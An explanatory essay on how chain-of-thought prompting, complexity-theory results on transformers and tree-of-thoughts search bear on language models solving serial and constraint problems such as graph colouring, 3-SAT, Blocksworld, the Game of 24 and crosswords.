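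Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on longer versions of three serial tasks. On Wei and colleagues' coin-flip task, accuracy averaged 56.4% without written steps, close to chance, and 98.9% with worked examples. Accuracy with worked examples first fell below 90% when the problem involved 31 people. When the task was to join the last letters of words, worked examples raised accuracy from 10.0% to 51.1%, but nearly all of that gain came from short lists. On longer lists, the answers tended to have the right letters in the wrong order or number.

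The third task was to simplify expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Worked examples raised accuracy from 24.1% to 50.4%, again mostly on short expressions. Stechly and colleagues used this task to test whether small errors accumulate. There are 118 sums, differences, products and quotients of two single digits that have a single-digit result, and GPT-4 Turbo and four other models got every one right. Since the models could carry out each operation without error, the researchers concluded that they had failed to learn the procedure from the examples.

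That doesn't rule out accumulating errors altogether. Doing one operation in isolation is easier than finding the innermost bracket in a long expression, working it out and copying the rest correctly. A model with perfect arithmetic can still make mistakes in finding and copying.

### Graph colouring without written steps

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), by the same group, tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which is a real constraint problem. The test used 100 randomly generated planar graphs, which can be drawn without any lines crossing. They had 10 to 17 points and an average of 24 lines. The prompt listed each line ("Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 2") and asked for a colouring with a stated number of colours. GPT-4 solved 16 of the 100.

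Picking from three colours at random would satisfy 24 lines about once in 17,000 attempts, so GPT-4 did much better than guessing. When it gave 15 answers for each graph, with more randomness in the sampling, at least one was right for about 40 graphs. A separate program had to pick out the correct ones, because GPT-4 could not reliably recognise them.

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, didn't improve graph colouring in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). The most common of 15 answers was right for 14% of the graphs, compared with 16% for a single answer. Voting suits problems with one right answer, but swapping the colours in a correct colouring gives another correct one. A three-colour solution therefore has six equivalent versions, which may split the vote.

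These figures are often quoted alongside the chain-of-thought results, but neither paper tested a prompt that asked for written steps. They give only the accuracy of directly prompted answers, so they cannot be used to measure a gain from chain-of-thought. A low score would be expected if the model had little room to work before choosing the first colour, and it does not show that written steps would also have failed.

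### Size, notation and length

All of these studies tested models on problems that are bigger than ordinary word problems and use unfamiliar notation, and many of the problems need long answers. Any of these differences could cause failures that look like trouble with interacting conditions.

Problem size is clearly part of the explanation, since accuracy fell with size on both serial and constraint problems. Answer length is also part of it. Stacking 20 blocks takes 38 moves, a pick-up and a put-down for each of 19 blocks, and one illegal move spoils the plan. But length can't explain the graph colouring result, because that answer is only a list of up to 17 colours.

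The group's own tests show how much the wording matters. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the structure of every Blocksworld problem but disguises the words, so that a move has a name such as "succumb" and the rules mention "pain". In *On the Self-Verification Limitations*, GPT-4 solved 40% of the ordinary problems and 4% of the disguised ones. Later models showed the same weakness. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the standard tasks and none of the disguised ones. Interacting conditions cannot explain these drops, because both versions have the same conditions.

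A test that isolates the effect of interaction has to vary how tightly the conditions constrain the solution while keeping size and wording roughly constant. Two studies from 2025 come close. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) used graphs of only four to eight points and sorted them by difficulty, according to whether simple partial solving methods could handle them. On the difficult types, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the other models not trained to reason at length were wrong more than 60% of the time, however the problem was worded. Because the graphs were so small, their size is unlikely to explain the errors.

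Some failures may also come from simply misreading the problem. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) traces many of the colouring errors of later models to features that were not in the problem. GPT-4 had also made such errors, claiming that two points were connected when they were not. A model that gets the connections wrong can fail even if its search is perfect.

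Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, varied the difficulty of random 3-SAT problems with at most ten unknowns. Difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to unknowns. When the ratio is low, there are many solutions and a solver easily finds one, and when it is high, there is usually no solution and the solver soon finds a contradiction. Near a ratio of 4.27, a random problem is about as likely to have a solution as not, and conventional solvers take longest.

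The models received these problems either as lists of clauses or as a restaurant order, where each diner is happy if at least one dish they like is included or at least one they dislike is left out. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at both ends of the range but fell to about 10% in the middle, and adding worked examples didn't help. The middle problems are shorter than those at the high end, so length doesn't explain the dip.

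Some of the success at the high end may be spurious, though. Hazra and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to associate long inputs with "no solution", which would usually be correct there. Among solvable problems, those with more solutions were easier for these models, as they would be for a solver that guesses. GPT-4o's written steps are consistent with guessing, since it chose values one after another and did not go back when a choice failed. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did far better throughout.

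This comparison of easy and hard problems is better evidence about interacting conditions than anything in the 2023 and 2024 studies. It shows that asking these models for steps did not get them to search. But the models wrote out steps for both the easy and the hard problems, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the steps helped.

### Prompts that spell out the conditions

The prompts may have been at fault, and a model might do better if told to list every condition and check each one. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an improvement on the N-queens problem, which is to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The fuller prompt stated the three rules, told the model to check each candidate square against every queen already on the board, fixed the answer format and included worked examples for boards of size 4 and 5. Average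 accuracy across seven open-weight models rose from 37.4% with a plain prompt to 90.0% with the fuller one.

This test is much easier than the full N-queens puzzle because the model had to place only the last queen, with the other N − 1 already in correct positions. Those queens occupy all the columns but one, and the puzzle is certain to have a solution, so the answer is always the empty column. For example, if the first three queens on a 4 × 4 board are in columns 2, 4 and 1, the last one goes in column 3. The column rule alone gives the answer, without any search or diagonal checks.

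The worked examples may also have given away some answers. The 4 × 4 board has only two solutions, so test problems of that size could easily repeat an example. The fuller prompt changed four things at once, so the result cannot show that listing the conditions caused the improvement. Even with this prompt, average accuracy fell from 97.7% on 4 × 4 boards to 79.4% on 12 × 12 ones. At most, the study shows that a detailed prompt can get small models to apply a rule they would otherwise overlook.

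In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of graph problem, from checking whether two points are connected to finding the greatest possible flow through a network. More elaborate prompting helped less on the more complex problems. Telling the model to construct the graph first, or describing a suitable algorithm to it, improved results by 3.07% to 16.85%, but the hardest kinds of problem remained unsolved.

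The strongest reply, on planning, comes from Sel, Jia and Jin (2025). In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, they argue that ordinary chain-of-thought examples go straight from the question to the answer without any wrong steps, and that a model copying them will do the same. This works for word problems, but not for problems in which one wrong step can leave the solver unable to recover.

Another prompting method uses worked examples that contain dead ends, in which the solver gives up on a line of moves and returns to an earlier point. In the full version, the solver also labels each position and writes out where every block now stands. The model does all of this in a single reply, with no outside program to check it. GPT-4 solved 35% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary chain-of-thought examples, 45% with examples of dead ends, and 82% with the full version, slightly above the 78% reported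 for people. In Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, the three figures were 14%, 24% and 80%.

These results undercut the claim that no prompt could get models of that generation to plan. The benefit depended on the model. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 25% to 77% on Blocksworld, but Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 4% to 5%. With the full method, GPT-4 wrote about 313 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with 67 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

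Showing GPT-4 how to search added 10 points in each domain, and the full method added another 37 in Blocksworld and 56 in Logistics. The full method also replaced carefully written search examples with partly random ones, but that change made almost no difference in separate tests on the Game of 24 and crosswords. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restating the position, which suggests that GPT-4 had been losing track of where things were and then making moves that were no longer legal.

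Blocksworld is a poor illustration of Sel and colleagues' point about irreversible mistakes, because a solver who puts a block in the wrong place can always move it again, though this makes the plan longer. The Game of 24 fits their argument better. Combining two numbers uses them up, so a player who combines the wrong pair has to go back to an earlier step.

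## Why written steps help with serial work, and what theory says about search

GPT-4 planned much better in Blocksworld when it wrote out the position of every block as it went. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, helps explain why written steps improve a model's performance so much. It also shows limits on how much they can help when a problem requires search.

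### Layers and dependent steps

The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position gather information from itself and the positions to its left, and a small network then processes the result. From the final output at the last position, the model calculates probabilities for the next token. The designers fix the number of layers, or depth, in advance. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers.

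A layer processes all positions in parallel, but a calculation that needs another position's result from the same layer has to wait for a later layer. The model can therefore do only a fixed number of successive rounds of computation for each token, however long the input is.

Suppose a model has to start with 7, add 5, double the result and subtract 4. To answer directly, it must compute 12 in one layer, 24 in a higher layer and 20 in a layer above that. Three steps fit easily, but a long enough series would not, unless the model had a shortcut. If the model writes "12" first, that token enters at the bottom layer, and every layer is available again for the doubling. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens of working has roughly $T \times L$ rounds of serial computation instead of $L$.

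Some serial problems have shortcuts. In Wei and colleagues' coin exercise, each flip seems to depend on the one before, but the coin ends heads up exactly when the number of flips is even, and a model can count flips in parallel. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-layer transformer can learn this task. So too few layers can't have been the reason LaMDA scored no better than chance on it without written steps. Researchers call a problem "inherently serial" only if it has no fast parallel method.

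### What researchers have proved about written steps

Theorists model parallel computation as circuits, networks of simple gates (AND, OR and NOT) that turn true/false inputs into a true/false output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A complexity class is a set of problems that some limited kind of machine can solve. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$.

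- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, if AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** adds majority gates, which output true when at least half of their inputs are true.
- **NC¹** allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of $n$.
- **L** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of $n$.
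- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **P/poly** contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit for each input length if necessary.

Leaving aside technicalities about how the circuits are specified, each class contains the one before it. AC⁰ is known to be smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a long row of inputs contains an even number of trues. TC⁰ is widely believed to be smaller than NC¹, but this has not been proved, and several of the results depend on it.

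#### Arithmetic and equations

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school exercises: evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that number, so that every value fits in one token. Modulo 11, for example, 7 plus 5 is 1.

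Their negative result assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that the model stores each number with about $\log n$ bits of precision, where $n$ is the input length. Under these assumptions, if the number of layers is fixed and the width (the length of the list of numbers at each position) grows polynomially with $n$, then beyond some input length no such transformer can directly answer all the arithmetic problems or all the equations.

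For any maximum problem length, Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer that solves the arithmetic problems using written steps, and a four-layer one that solves the equations the same way. Neither needs to be wider for longer problems. On each line of the arithmetic chain, the transformer carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression.

The equations are a constraint problem because the solver must find values for several unknowns that satisfy every equation at once. The chain solves them by Gaussian elimination, which uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, then does the same for the next unknown. This method requires no guessing and provides a definite order of steps, which the problem itself doesn't specify.

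Feng and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed size can write out the steps of dynamic programming, the technique that solved the list problem in *Faith and Fate*. The proof requires that the number of subproblems grow polynomially with input size, that each subproblem depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and input tokens, and that a small network can calculate each step. General backtracking search fails the first condition. Each of $n$ yes/no unknowns can be yes, no or undecided, so there are $3^n$ possible partial solutions, or 81 for the four guests and 59,049 for ten.

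They then trained small transformers on a million examples of each task. Three-layer models trained on written solutions were almost perfect at every difficulty level, even on sets of five equations, whose chains run to about 500 tokens. Models trained on answers alone mostly scored below 60%, including some with more layers. The experiment tested training on written steps and involved no prompting.

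#### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, one for the output of each gate. To produce each token, the model uses attention to look up the gate's inputs in the problem or in the text it has already written.

Checking one proposed guest list against the four conditions takes a circuit of three NOT gates, four OR gates and three AND gates, so a chain of ten tokens can do it. Trying all sixteen lists this way takes sixteen times as many tokens, plus a few to combine the results. With thirty guests, there are more than a billion lists to check.

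Li and colleagues' transformers round every number to a constant number of bits, and their width grows only as $\log n$. Without written steps, constant-precision transformers stay within AC⁰, even if their width is polynomial. Written steps therefore provably make these transformers more powerful. With about $\log n$ bits of precision, the limit without written steps is TC⁰, and the claim that steps add power depends on an unproved conjecture.

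Chains of about $\log n$ tokens add no computational power in this sense, because there are only polynomially many chains of that length, and a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

Li and colleagues also tested small transformers on composing permutations, which means applying a series of shuffles to five items. This resembles the BIG-Bench Hard task of tracking people who swap objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five items.

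In one condition of this experiment, "hint" training gave the model the same information as the chain by teaching it to predict the intermediate results, but the model could not read them back as input. On the inherently serial tasks, the models that wrote and reread the steps still did much better, especially when they had few layers. Li and colleagues connect this to Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots cannot replace written steps, since the dots give the model no intermediate results to read.

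#### How the length of the chain matters

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written tokens to computing time. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer to an input of length $n$. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2).$$

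$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. The left side holds because a transformer can simulate one step of the machine with each token. The right side holds because a conventional computer can simulate the transformer in time that grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

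For the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal make idealised assumptions: attention looks only at earlier positions, it either ignores a position or weights all the chosen positions equally, and each layer rescales its numbers in a slightly modified way. Precision grows with the logarithm of the total length, including the chain. The right side holds with or without the architectural changes.

The table lists their results alongside those of Li and colleagues for constant precision. Its third row refers to regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one pass through the input. The coin exercise is an example.

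| Length of the chain | Merrill and Sabharwal (precision of about log *n* bits) | Li and colleagues (constant precision) |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | Within TC⁰, from earlier work | Within AC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Within L | Within AC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Includes every regular language | Includes every regular language |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

The bottom row differs because Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use a single transformer for all lengths. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a study of which logical formulas describe transformers, sums up Li and colleagues' result as showing that, with a chain of thought, the number of layers no longer has to grow with the size of the problem.

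### A constraint problem that never needs a guess

Merrill and Sabharwal mention Horn satisfiability as one problem that a chain of polynomial length can solve and, if standard conjectures hold, a direct answer cannot. It is a form of SAT in which each clause contains at most one unknown without a "not" in front of it, so each clause has the form "if these are all true, that is true" or "these are not all true". In the guest list, "if Ann comes, Bob comes" and "Ann and Cy will not both come" are Horn clauses. "Ann or Dee must come" isn't, because it offers a choice between two people.

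A solver for Horn problems starts with every unknown false. Whenever all the "if" parts of a clause are true, it sets the clause's conclusion to true, and it continues until nothing changes. If a "not all true" clause is then broken, the problem has no solution. This procedure is entirely constraint propagation. The solver makes an unknown true only when the clauses force it to, so it never has to undo a change. With $n$ unknowns, it makes at most $n$ changes.

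Horn satisfiability is also inherently serial, as far as anyone knows. It is P-complete, meaning every problem in P can be easily translated into it, so a fast parallel method for Horn problems would give one for everything in P. Horn problems are hard to parallelize because one deduction may depend on two others, each of which depends on more.

A constraint problem can also be inherently serial. For such problems, the theory predicts a large benefit from written steps, as it does for long arithmetic.

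The guest list becomes a Horn problem if "Dee comes" is replaced with its opposite, "Dee stays at home". The fourth condition then reads "if Dee stays at home, Ann comes", so all four conditions are Horn clauses. The method starts with Ann, Bob and Cy not coming and Dee not staying at home. This already meets every condition, so the method stops with Dee as the only guest, which is one of the three valid lists. The host who began with Ann had to backtrack, but this version of the problem needs no guessing. Many problems with three unknowns in each clause can't be reworded this way.

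### Search with a long enough chain

SAT and constraint satisfaction are both NP-complete in general. With polynomial-length chains, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, so such a transformer can solve every SAT problem this way if and only if P = NP. In Li and colleagues' setting, the equivalent question is whether the NP-complete problems are in P/poly. Both questions are open, though most theorists expect that the NP-complete problems are not in P/poly.

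P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised readers of the blog Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, and they quote the theorist Scott Aaronson as feeling that a proof is "not far".

A longer chain can perform the search. A program can solve any SAT problem by backtracking, and a transformer can imitate that program by writing about one token for each step. The chain therefore needs about as many tokens as the program takes steps, which is an enormous number in the worst case.

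Until October 2026, many theorists assumed that a chain solving 3-SAT had to be exponentially long. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT with $n$ unknowns takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. By the left side of Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a chain can now, in principle, solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ tokens, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c>0$.

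This makes no difference to puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger problem. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. Practical SAT solvers use this method, which backtracks and records each failed combination as a new clause.

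### Choosing the first value of an answer

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, studied models that must write a valid answer from left to right. Their central example is a logical formula followed by values that make it true. Checking that the values satisfy the formula is easy, but writing them one at a time may not be.

Suppose a model could quickly choose, for any solvable formula, a first value that belongs to some solution. Fixing that value leaves a smaller formula that is still solvable, so the model could choose every remaining value in the same way. Running the model and checking its answer would then solve SAT quickly, because a failed check would mean that the formula had no solution. Choosing the first value correctly is therefore, in general, about as hard as solving the whole problem.

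Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for models that have a polynomial number of parameters and spend polynomial time on each token. More training data or a larger model of the same kind would not remove the limit.

The guest list poses this difficulty at the first name, because whether Ann can come depends on Bob and Cy. To pick each of the three valid lists equally often, a model must include Ann with probability 0, Bob with overall probability 1/3, and Cy with overall probability 2/3. Getting these probabilities right in effect requires counting the solutions.

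The difficulty depends on the order of the names. Suppose the model decides Cy first, then Bob, Ann and Dee. Either choice for Cy is safe. If Cy stays at home, Bob must too, by condition 2. If Cy comes, Bob may do either. Ann can't come, because condition 3 rules her out if Cy is coming and condition 1 rules her out if Bob isn't. Dee then has to come. The model can decide each name by checking one condition against what it has already written. For this reason, some researchers train models on solutions written in an order that lets each step be worked out from the earlier ones.

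Chain-of-thought prompting can avoid this problem because it lets the model write other tokens before it starts the answer. Lin and colleagues consider a related alternative, models that generate hidden material along with the text. If the chain is polynomial in length and each token takes polynomial time, however, the whole reply takes polynomial time, and a model that replies this way cannot solve every SAT problem unless P = NP.

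### Guessing without going back

The cost of not revising is easy to calculate. Imagine a puzzle with ten yes/no unknowns and one solution. A model that guesses each value at random, and never changes one, succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

Sampling many chains helps only modestly when each has a 1/1024 chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 independent chains succeeds is $1-(1023/1024)^{100}$, or about 9%, and it takes 710 chains to make success more likely than not. The right chain must then be identified, and taking the most common answer won't find it if the right answer appears only once.

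A single chain that revises its guesses does much better. If every wrong guess immediately leads to a contradiction, the model needs at most ten corrections. If contradictions appear only after all ten values are in place, the chain may have to try all 1,024 combinations, but it will find the solution. Most puzzles fall in between, and propagation helps by exposing contradictions earlier.

More accurate guesses also raise the success rate. A model that is right 70% of the time on each value completes the puzzle in 2.8% of attempts, and 100 chains include a success about 94% of the time. In a small puzzle with several solutions, even random guessing works well. A randomly chosen guest list satisfies all four conditions three times in sixteen, so ten random lists include a valid one about 87% of the time. Sampling many answers can therefore seem effective on small problems and fail completely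 on larger ones of the same kind.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones. In their graph connectivity problems, the model must determine which points a set of lines connects. A solver following a long path has to know where each step led before taking the next, and short chains that start afresh can't build on one another.

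Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A transformer with about $\log n$ bits of precision stays within TC⁰ when its chain is about $\log n$ tokens long. Voting over polynomially many such chains only adds more majority gates, so the whole procedure stays within TC⁰. If the usual conjectures hold, this kind of voting therefore can't solve an inherently serial problem, whereas a single chain of polynomial length can.

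These arguments don't imply that long chains are better on every task. If each chain contains all the steps a problem needs and its errors are random, voting across chains can correct some of those errors. Adding chains doesn't help if each one stops before the necessary work is done.

### Training data and the structure of the steps

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, look to the training data to explain how a model comes to write useful steps. Texts usually discuss a few closely related things at a time, so a model may have read often about how A relates to B and how B relates to C, but never about A and C together. It can then estimate the relation between A and C better by going through B than directly.

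"Why Think Step by Step? Reasoning Emerges from the Locality of Experience" proves that going through intermediate variables reduces the error of a direct estimate. The proof covers a simple model trained on neighbouring variables from a chain, where each variable depends directly only on the one before it. The paper also tests a language model trained on samples from more complicated networks, with only some of the variables shown in each sample. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables that appeared together in training strongly influenced each other.

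This account suits questions that require a model to connect separate pieces of knowledge. It applies less directly to a logic grid, where the prompt contains every clue. Training could teach the local skill of using each clue, but the model also has to choose which clue to use next and notice when a guess has failed. A model that has mostly read finished solutions will have seen few examples of either, which is close to Sel and colleagues' complaint about worked examples that contain no wrong turns.

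*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) takes what its subtitle calls a Markovian perspective. A process is Markovian if its next state depends only on its present one. Once a model has written 24 in the sum, it needs only the 24 and the remaining instruction, not the 7 or the 12. To backtrack, a host who has Ann, Bob and Cy on the list must also remember that Ann was a guess and that Bob and Cy followed from that guess.

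A solver can make backtracking a Markovian process by treating the whole record of its search as the state, but then it has to write that record down or reconstruct it from earlier text. GPT-4's improvement in Sel and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, because a model that restates the position can choose its next move from the latest lines alone.

### From the theorems to real models

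The negative theorems apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and they don't establish how long the inputs must be for a model with dozens of layers. They therefore can't explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to colour graphs of four to eight points, or why Llama 3.1 70B accepted an LSAT timetable that broke a rule. A circuit can check all the conditions on a proposed answer in parallel, so checking is the part of a constraint problem that least requires a long chain.

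The positive theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Feng and colleagues' small model, trained on expressions with up to 15 operations, still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. In Dziri and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 learned the written steps for multiplication but still failed on larger numbers. Both results are compatible with the theorems. The experiments differ in the task, the training and how far the test problems were from the training problems, and nobody has worked out which of these matters most.

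The constructed transformers also make no mistakes, so the theorems leave out the accumulating errors that Dziri and colleagues described.

Feng and colleagues leave open how a prompt triggers a chain of thought. Their theorems, like those of Li and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal, describe what a model could do with a chain of a given length. These results support the claim that long written reasoning can help with search, but they don't show that asking for steps will make a model search.

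A full search would often have been feasible on small puzzles. Hazra and colleagues' 3-SAT problems had at most ten unknowns, so there were at most 1,024 combinations, and a solver that used propagation would have tried far fewer. If GPT-4o had backtracked when a choice failed, the search would have fit in a chain of practical length.

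## Tree of thoughts: searching over partial solutions

If a model doesn't go back when a choice fails, an outside program can make it do so. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 suggest and judge small steps while an ordinary search program decided which ones to follow up. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 4% of their Game of 24 problems, and the tree search solved 74%. The comparison favors the tree search because it used far more computation than a single chain. Later studies also question whether a language model should do the judging.

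### How the search works

A thought here is a piece of text that takes a solution one step further, such as one equation or one word of a crossword. A partial solution consists of the question $x$ and the thoughts chosen so far, $s=[x,z_1,\dots,z_i]$. The partial solutions form a tree whose root is the question alone, and each branch adds a possible next thought. The program stores the tree, and the model receives only the partial solutions that the program sends it.

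Anyone applying the method to a new problem has to decide how big a thought should be. Yao and colleagues advise making it small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, since a whole book is usually too big to write well. It should also be big enough for the model to judge whether it is likely to lead to a solution, and a single token is usually too small for that.

The next decision is how to generate candidate thoughts. If the thoughts are long, such as a plan for a short passage, the program can send the same prompt several times, because the replies will differ. If they are short, the replies would often be identical, so the prompt asks for several different next steps in one reply.

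The model then evaluates the candidates, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing several and voting for the best. Voting suits writing tasks, where a score for a single candidate means little. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 labels each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" by whether they can still make 24. A quick trial shows that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are plainly too small to reach it. The program samples each label three times and combines the results.

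Finally, the program needs a search order. Breadth-first search advances several partial solutions together, one step at a time. If $S_{t-1}$ is the set kept after the previous step, $G(s)$ the thoughts proposed for $s$, and $b$ the breadth, then

$$S'_t=\{[s,z] : s\in S_{t-1},\ z\in G(s)\},\qquad S_t=\text{the } b \text{ best-scoring members of } S'_t.$$

Depth-first search, which the host with the guest list used, follows the most promising thought at each step until it completes a solution or the score drops too low. It then returns to the previous partial solution and tries the next candidate. Dropping a low-scoring partial solution, along with everything that would have grown from it, is called pruning.

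Jieyi Long independently proposed a similar scheme in 2023 and tested it on small Sudoku puzzles. In Long's version, a conventional program rather than the model checks whether a partly filled grid breaks a rule, a difference that turned out to matter a good deal.

### The Game of 24

One game in *Tree of Thoughts* is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each move combines two numbers into one, so a game takes three moves. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

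Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 looks just as reasonable, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, and the closest those can get to 24 is 13 × 13 ÷ 10 = 16.9. A chain that opens this way fails unless the model notices and starts again. In the tree, the program gets several opening moves from GPT-4 and asks it how promising each one looks before committing to any. If GPT-4 labels 10, 13 and 13 "impossible", the program drops that branch.

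Yao and colleagues took 100 relatively hard games from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. The direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts each contained five worked examples.

| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3 |
| One chain | 4.0 |
| Most common answer from 100 chains (self-consistency) | 9.0 |
| Direct answer, with up to ten rounds of revision when wrong | 27 |
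| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33 |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree, breadth 1 | 45 |
| Tree, breadth 5 | 74 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score by 3.3 points here. In about 60% of the chains, the first equation was already invalid or left numbers that couldn't make 24. Lin and colleagues described this difficulty in their proof about choosing the first value of an answer.

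If every chain independently had a 4% chance of success on every game, at least one of 100 chains would succeed about 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 49%. The chains must therefore have kept failing on the same games. Sampling more chains helps with games that GPT-4 sometimes gets right, but does little for games where it nearly always starts badly.

The program succeeds on the Game of 24 by evaluating several moves, and looking a little way ahead, before choosing. It doesn't backtrack in the strict sense, because it can't return to a branch it has dropped, even with a breadth of 5. With a breadth of 1, it keeps only the best-scoring candidate at each step, yet it still solved 45% of the games.

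Proposing good moves also mattered more than scoring them. Using tree search, GPT-3.5 alone solved 19% of the games. When GPT-4 proposed the moves and GPT-3.5 scored them, they solved 64%. With the roles reversed, they solved 31%.

#### What a solved game costs

According to the appendix to *Tree of Thoughts*, the tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game and cost \$0.74, while 100 chains generated 6,700 tokens and cost \$0.47, and 100 direct answers generated 1,800 tokens and cost \$0.13. At the token prices that account for the other two costs, the tree search should have cost about \$0.37, not \$0.74.

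Going by the published costs, each solved game cost \$1.00 with the tree, \$0.96 with 100 chains and \$0.39 with 100 direct answers. The tree did not lower the cost per solution, but it solved games that the samples missed. The sampling figures also assume a way to pick out the one correct answer among a hundred, which a program can easily do here and for most constraint problems.

### Crosswords, pruning and backtracking

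Crosswords are a better test of interacting conditions. Yao and colleagues used twenty 5 × 5 puzzles, each with five clues across and five down, and a depth-first search of at most 100 steps. GPT-4 suggested words for the remaining clues and rated its confidence in each. After every word, the program worked out which letters the crossing words must now contain. For example, if the top row is "tasks" and the second is "motor", the first word down has to begin with "tm". GPT-4 then judged whether each remaining clue could still be filled. If it judged any clue impossible, the program pruned the branch and backtracked.

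The program therefore does part of the constraint propagation by turning placed words into required letters. GPT-4 seemed to lose track of this kind of bookkeeping in Blocksworld.

| Method | Letters correct (%) | Words correct (%) | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree, counting the best grid it reached | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
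| Tree without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Removing backtracking reduced accuracy the most. Without it, the program kept filling in the most promising clue for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words, but it never returned to an earlier grid. Word accuracy fell from 60% to 20%, not far above the 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting. When words constrain one another, most of the benefit of tree search seems to come from being able to undo a choice.

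Without pruning, the search wandered and scores fell. But pruning also discarded good grids, because GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct word impossible. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". The unpruned search found the correct solution to four of the twenty puzzles but submitted only one of them. The pruned search couldn't solve three of those four in 100 steps. Each of the twenty puzzles is worth five points in the last column, so that column is a rough guide at best.

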